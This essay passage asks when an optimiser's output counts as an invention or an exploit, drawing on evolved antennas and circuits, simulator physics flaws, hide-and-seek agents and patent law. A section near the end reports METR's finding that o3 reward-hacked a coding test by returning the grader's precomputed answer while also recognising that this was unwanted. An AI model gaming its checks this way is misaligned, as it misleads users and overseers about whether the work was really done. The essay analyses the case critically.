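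In 2019 OpenAI published an experiment in which programs learned, by trial and reward, to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with boxes and ramps. The hiders scored by staying out of the seekers' sight. The two teams developed six strategies and counterstrategies in turn, including some that the researchers "did not know our environment supported". One was box surfing, the researchers' name for a seeker climbing onto a box and riding it across the arena to look over the hiders' walls. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had expected chasing and fort-building, but not box surfing.

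Packt Hub, a technology news site, explains why the simulated players could ride a box. They move by applying forces to themselves, and they can grab a box while standing on it. A real person who stands on a box and pulls it forward pushes it backward just as hard with their feet, so a steady pull gets them nowhere. In the simulator, the force on the player had no opposite force on the box or anything else, so the player and the box moved together.

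The hiders also abused a flaw in the simulator's contact physics, which calculates the forces between touching objects, to push the ramps out of the play area, so the seekers had nothing to climb. In another trick, a hider took a box and ran away with it endlessly. This needed no false physics, because the rules had no penalty for leaving the play area.

An evolved antenna could have failed in the same way. Derek Linden, who later worked on the ST5 antenna, warned in his doctoral thesis, *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms* (1997), that a careless encoding can lead a search to antennas that "simulate well but are not physically feasible". He used NEC2, an earlier version of the simulator that scored the ST5 designs.

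NEC2 treats two wires as connected only if they meet at their ends. If a bent arm crosses itself elsewhere, the simulator calculates the currents as if the wires did not touch. In a metal arm, the crossing is a joint and the current takes another route. Selecting for score alone does not rule out such shapes. Linden also tried antennas that branch like a tree, as the first ST5 antennas could, and wrote that these almost certainly broke the simulator's assumptions.

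An antenna much smaller than a few wavelengths normally can't concentrate its power strongly in one direction, but a simulated one may seem to if it builds up very strong electric and magnetic fields close to its wires. Engineers call this *supergain*. Wires simulated as perfect metal, with no resistance, can sustain these fields without losing energy, but real wires heat up and lose it. The rule of thumb in Linden's thesis is that an antenna is in supergain if its gain exceeds 4a/λ, where 2a is its largest dimension and λ is the wavelength.

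One test is whether the simulated values are physically possible. The VSWR, which measures how much power an antenna reflects, can never be below 1, but one amateur who evolved antennas found that his simulation returned negative values for certain arrangements of wire. A search that minimizes a product of VSWRs would favor those arrangements. The ST5 scoring had some protection because Lohn's group had set a floor of 1.1 for another reason.

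Whether a design depends on false physics is sometimes a matter of degree. Linden evolved an antenna 5.16 wavelengths long with a gain of 17 decibels, or about 50 times, far above the limit of about 10 times given by the supergain rule. He built it, and measurements confirmed that it beat a conventional design by about 1 decibel. One of his bent-wire antennas also worked when built, but its gain varied by about 5 decibels over a real metal sheet 1.2 metres square, compared with about 1 decibel in the simulation, which assumed an infinite sheet.

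The hide-and-seek game is the strongest counterexample to the test. Box surfing relies on an effect that does not exist in reality, but it was a good way to win the game, and the hiders eventually learned a defence against it. A video game company might keep it. False physics is a defect only if somebody means to use the result outside the simulator, so the test adds little once we know the conditions of use.

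### Explanation

An engineer can use a simulator to predict what changing one bend in the antenna will do. Thompson and Layzell could do this for part of the tone circuit's mechanism, but not for the effect that lets the chip register how long a pulse lasted. Nobody can explain the ten oscillators. The radio circuits and the NOT gate are much better understood, since Bird and Layzell could say what the tracks, the open switch and the oscilloscope contributed.

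The devices that look most like exploits are easier to explain than the oscillators that did what Layzell wanted, which is a problem for anyone who takes explanation as the mark of an invention. This is probably because a borrowed signal or path has one main cause, which an experimenter can find by unplugging things. An oscillator that works by the combined behaviour of ten transistors and many switches has no single cause to remove.

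Many useful inventions have also come into use before anyone could explain them. The crystal detector in early radio sets was a thin wire touching a piece of mineral. It let current through more easily in one direction than in the other, which is how it extracted the sound from a radio wave. Greenleaf Whittier Pickard patented a silicon version in 1906, and listeners used such detectors through the 1920s, but physicists worked out a satisfactory theory of these contacts only in the late 1930s. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still argue about how they work.

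But surgeons had watched many patients wake up, and listeners had tried many crystals, so experience covered the conditions that theory could not. The evolved circuits lack that experience. An explanation lets an engineer predict how a device will behave in untested conditions, so a device without one has to be tested in more conditions. Thompson published only a few such tests of the 1996 circuit.

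### Legal standards for an invention

Under Title 35 of the United States Code, a device must be "new and useful" to be patented, and it must not have been obvious, given what was already known, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. The application must also describe the invention clearly enough for such a person to make and use it, a condition called *enablement*. The European Patent Convention has similar conditions, with "inventive step" in place of non-obviousness and "industrial application" in place of usefulness.

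The judgements below are an informal application of the statute to the five devices, and none comes from a court or a patent office.

The antenna would probably qualify for a patent. Its shape was new, its designers say an expert would be unlikely to produce it, and any workshop could copy it from a list of the wire's bends. A lawyer might object that running a known type of search on a known type of wire was obvious. Under the statute, how an invention was made does not count against it, so using an automated search does not in itself rule out a patent. But the inventor must be a human being, as a US appeals court ruled in 2022 in a case about an AI system named as sole inventor. Lohn's group chose a single arm, excluded branches and set every target, so its members have a good claim to be the inventors.

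Enablement would be a difficult test for the tone circuit. Its 1,800 bits describe the configuration exactly, but a reader who loads them onto another chip will probably not get the same clean output. The patent application could instead tell the reader to continue the search from Thompson's final population. US courts allow some trial and error if it is not "undue". In 1988 an appeals court accepted a patent application on antibodies although readers would have had to screen many cell cultures to find suitable ones. In Thompson's 1996 experiment, seven hours of further evolution restored the tone circuit in a second region of the same chip. That might count as routine in the same way, but the experiment did not show that it would be enough on another chip.

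Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, a patent applicant who can't fully describe a microorganism in words can deposit a sample with a recognised collection, and others can obtain it from there. Thompson could have deposited his chip, but it can't multiply as a microbe does, so only one person at a time could have used the invention.

The ten oscillators have the same problem, but worse, because a reader's own transistors would shift the frequency. The radio circuits fail the usefulness test if they are claimed as oscillators. The NOT gate fails the novelty test if it is claimed simply as a NOT gate, since such gates had been in use for decades.

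US courts do not require inventors to know how or why their inventions work, but inventors must still teach others how to achieve the result. An appeals court stated this rule in 1989, when it considered Joseph Newman's patent application for a machine that supposedly gave out more energy than it took in. The court upheld the refusal of the patent because tests at the National Bureau of Standards had found that the machine did not do what Newman claimed.

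The weakness of the legal test is that applicants choose the claims it applies to. Layzell could have dropped the word "oscillator" and claimed the radio as a detector of electrical interference. A patent examiner would then have compared it with other detectors, and Layzell's original task would not have affected the decision. The human-competitive criteria, under which the antenna won its prize, have the same weakness.

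### The verdicts together

The table gives each device's result on its original task:

| Device | Endorsement | Conditions of use | Own function | Real physics | Explanation | Legal standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's antenna | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | probably |
| tone circuit | yes | on its own chip, near 31 °C | yes | yes | partly | doubtful (description) |
| ten oscillators | provisionally | on their own board, not always | probably | yes | no | doubtful (description) |
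| radio circuits | no | no | no | yes | mostly | no |
| oscilloscope-grounded gate | probably not | only with the oscilloscope or a resistor | no | yes | yes | no |

The radio and the NOT gate have nearly identical rows. The important difference is that Layzell could have repaired the gate with one resistor and kept the rest of the circuit, while removing the outside source the radio relied on would have left no signal.

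### The same device with another task

Suppose a company sold the tone circuit as a sealed module containing one chip and a small device that holds the chip's case at 31 °C. The company states on the label that the input must be a square wave at 1 or 10 kHz, and it evolves each configuration on the chip that will run it. Some of the most accurate quartz oscillators also use an oven to keep the crystal at a constant temperature, and nobody regards the oven as a trick.

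The tone circuit passes under those conditions of use, but how long it would last is still unknown. Manufacturers often estimate a part's lifespan by running it hot for some weeks, assuming that heat speeds up known kinds of wear. They could not do this here, because the circuit already makes errors at 43 °C and nobody knows which property of the silicon does the timing or how that property wears. The company would have to run modules at 31 °C for years and count the failures. The module would be an invention but a poor product, since an ordinary clock and counter would do the job on any chip.

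Suppose the radio's task were instead to report whether a nearby computer is switched on. The computer's signal would then be the input, as the tones were for Thompson's circuit, so using it would no longer count as borrowing. The physics is real, the explanation is good, and a designer who wanted a detector would be pleased. But the circuit could well fail in the conditions of use, because some of Layzell's circuits also responded to a nearby hand.

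Changing the task seems too easy, however, because anyone who chooses the new task after seeing what the device does can call any failure an invention. The remedy is to state the new task first and then run a new test that the device can fail. For the radio, the experimenter could set the detection threshold in advance, then toss a coin before each of 20 trials to decide whether the computer is on. A circuit that guessed would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If the radio passed at several distances and with people walking about, it would count as a detector, though it would still be a failed oscillator.

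### Can a blind search cheat?

Some people object that words such as "cheat" and "exploit" don't apply to evolution, because cheating means knowingly breaking a rule. Thompson writes that evolution does not "know" that the FPGA's designers meant its gates to behave as logic, so it uses whatever the transistors happen to do. Layzell's algorithm compared numbers and flipped bits. It had no representation of an oscillator, so it couldn't have knowingly broken a rule about making one. Salon's reporter wrote that the radio cheated, and Lohn told him that "Evolution is sneaky", but both were speaking loosely.

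The objection is right that cheating requires intent, but "exploit", in the sense that matters to an engineer, describes only how a result relates to a task. A nurse must throw away a thermometer that is stuck at 37 °C, whatever the reason it is stuck. It is more dangerous than one that shows nothing, because its reading looks like a healthy patient's. The radio's score was misleading in the same way.

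Supporters of this reply should accept that if an exploit is a mismatch between a result and somebody's task, there can be no exploits where nobody has set a task. One of the bones of the mammalian ear was once part of the gills, but nobody calls it an exploit. Bird and Layzell could describe the radio as a new sensor because they set aside Layzell's original task and looked at the radio as biologists look at the ear.

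Nothing inside the search can separate inventions from exploits. Someone who watched only the bits and the scores in Layzell's 20 runs could not have told which circuits were radios. Dharna and colleagues similarly say that in machine learning, the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and pathological exploits.

### Systems that can represent the intent

Unlike evolutionary algorithms, language models can describe what a user wants. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. The program searched the running software for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned that instead of calculating its own. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions,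 it answered no every time.

The result would be judged the same way if a blind search had produced it. The program fails the endorsement test because the user wanted a calculation. It also fails the conditions-of-use test because, outside the evaluation, there is no scoring program with a ready answer. Like the NOT gate that needed the oscilloscope, it worked only while the measuring equipment was present.

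The verdict on the system that produced a design may change if the system can tell what its designer wants. Layzell's algorithm had no access to his wishes, so it could not have used them to avoid the radio. If a model can tell that a shortcut is unwanted and takes it anyway, the model is at fault as well as the scoring. Fixing the score would close one loophole, but the model would still be ready to use others. An engineer can also ask such a model to point out unwanted shortcuts before anyone relies on its work, which was impossible with Thompson's population of bit strings.

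The ten identical answers are weaker evidence of a knowing choice than they seem. They show that o3 could classify the shortcut as unwanted when asked, but not that this classification played any part when it took the shortcut. A person can likewise recognise a mistake only after someone points it out. Calling o3's behaviour "cheating" is therefore disputable, but the word is wrong for Layzell's search, because an evolutionary algorithm can't classify a shortcut as unwanted even when asked.

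### The tests that survive

Two of the six tests matter most. These are endorsement, with the task stated in advance, and performance in the conditions of use. A device is an invention for a given task if the person who set the task would accept it while knowing what it relies on, and if it works where people will use it. Checking that it works there requires testing it under conditions that did not contribute to its score. Otherwise the test can miss the same problems the search missed.

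The other tests support these two. A device that relies on false physics will fail in the conditions of use once it is built, so the real-physics test gives an early warning. The own-function test flags borrowed signals and supplies, but the clocks show that the designer must then decide whether the borrowing is allowed. An explanation substitutes for testing in conditions that nobody has tried. Legal standards settle whether the public should grant someone a monopoly in return for a description, which is a separate question.

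Neither of the two main tests is enough alone. If we tested only whether a device works under its conditions of use, we would accept an "oscillator" that its maker sells with a small hidden transmitter, even though its owner would reject how it works. Testing only for endorsement would mean accepting Newman's machine, because its designer sincerely believed in it.

People who accept both tests can still disagree about the tone circuit, because Thompson's task did not specify which chips the circuit had to work on. Engineers expect to load the same FPGA configuration file onto thousands of chips, and someone with this expectation will think that portability was part of the task. But Thompson was running an experiment on one chip, and his task can just as reasonably be read as limited to that chip. This problem did not arise with the antenna, because NASA had written down its conditions.

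They can also disagree about how much testing makes up for a missing explanation. Elektor doubts that anyone can fully verify a circuit that a human can't understand. That is a good reason to keep the ten oscillators out of a heart pacemaker, but a weaker reason to keep them out of a toy, where a failure would do little harm and the manufacturer could test every unit before selling it. Lohn's two schools of engineers may disagree less than they seem to, since the one that accepts black boxes still has to decide how long to test them.
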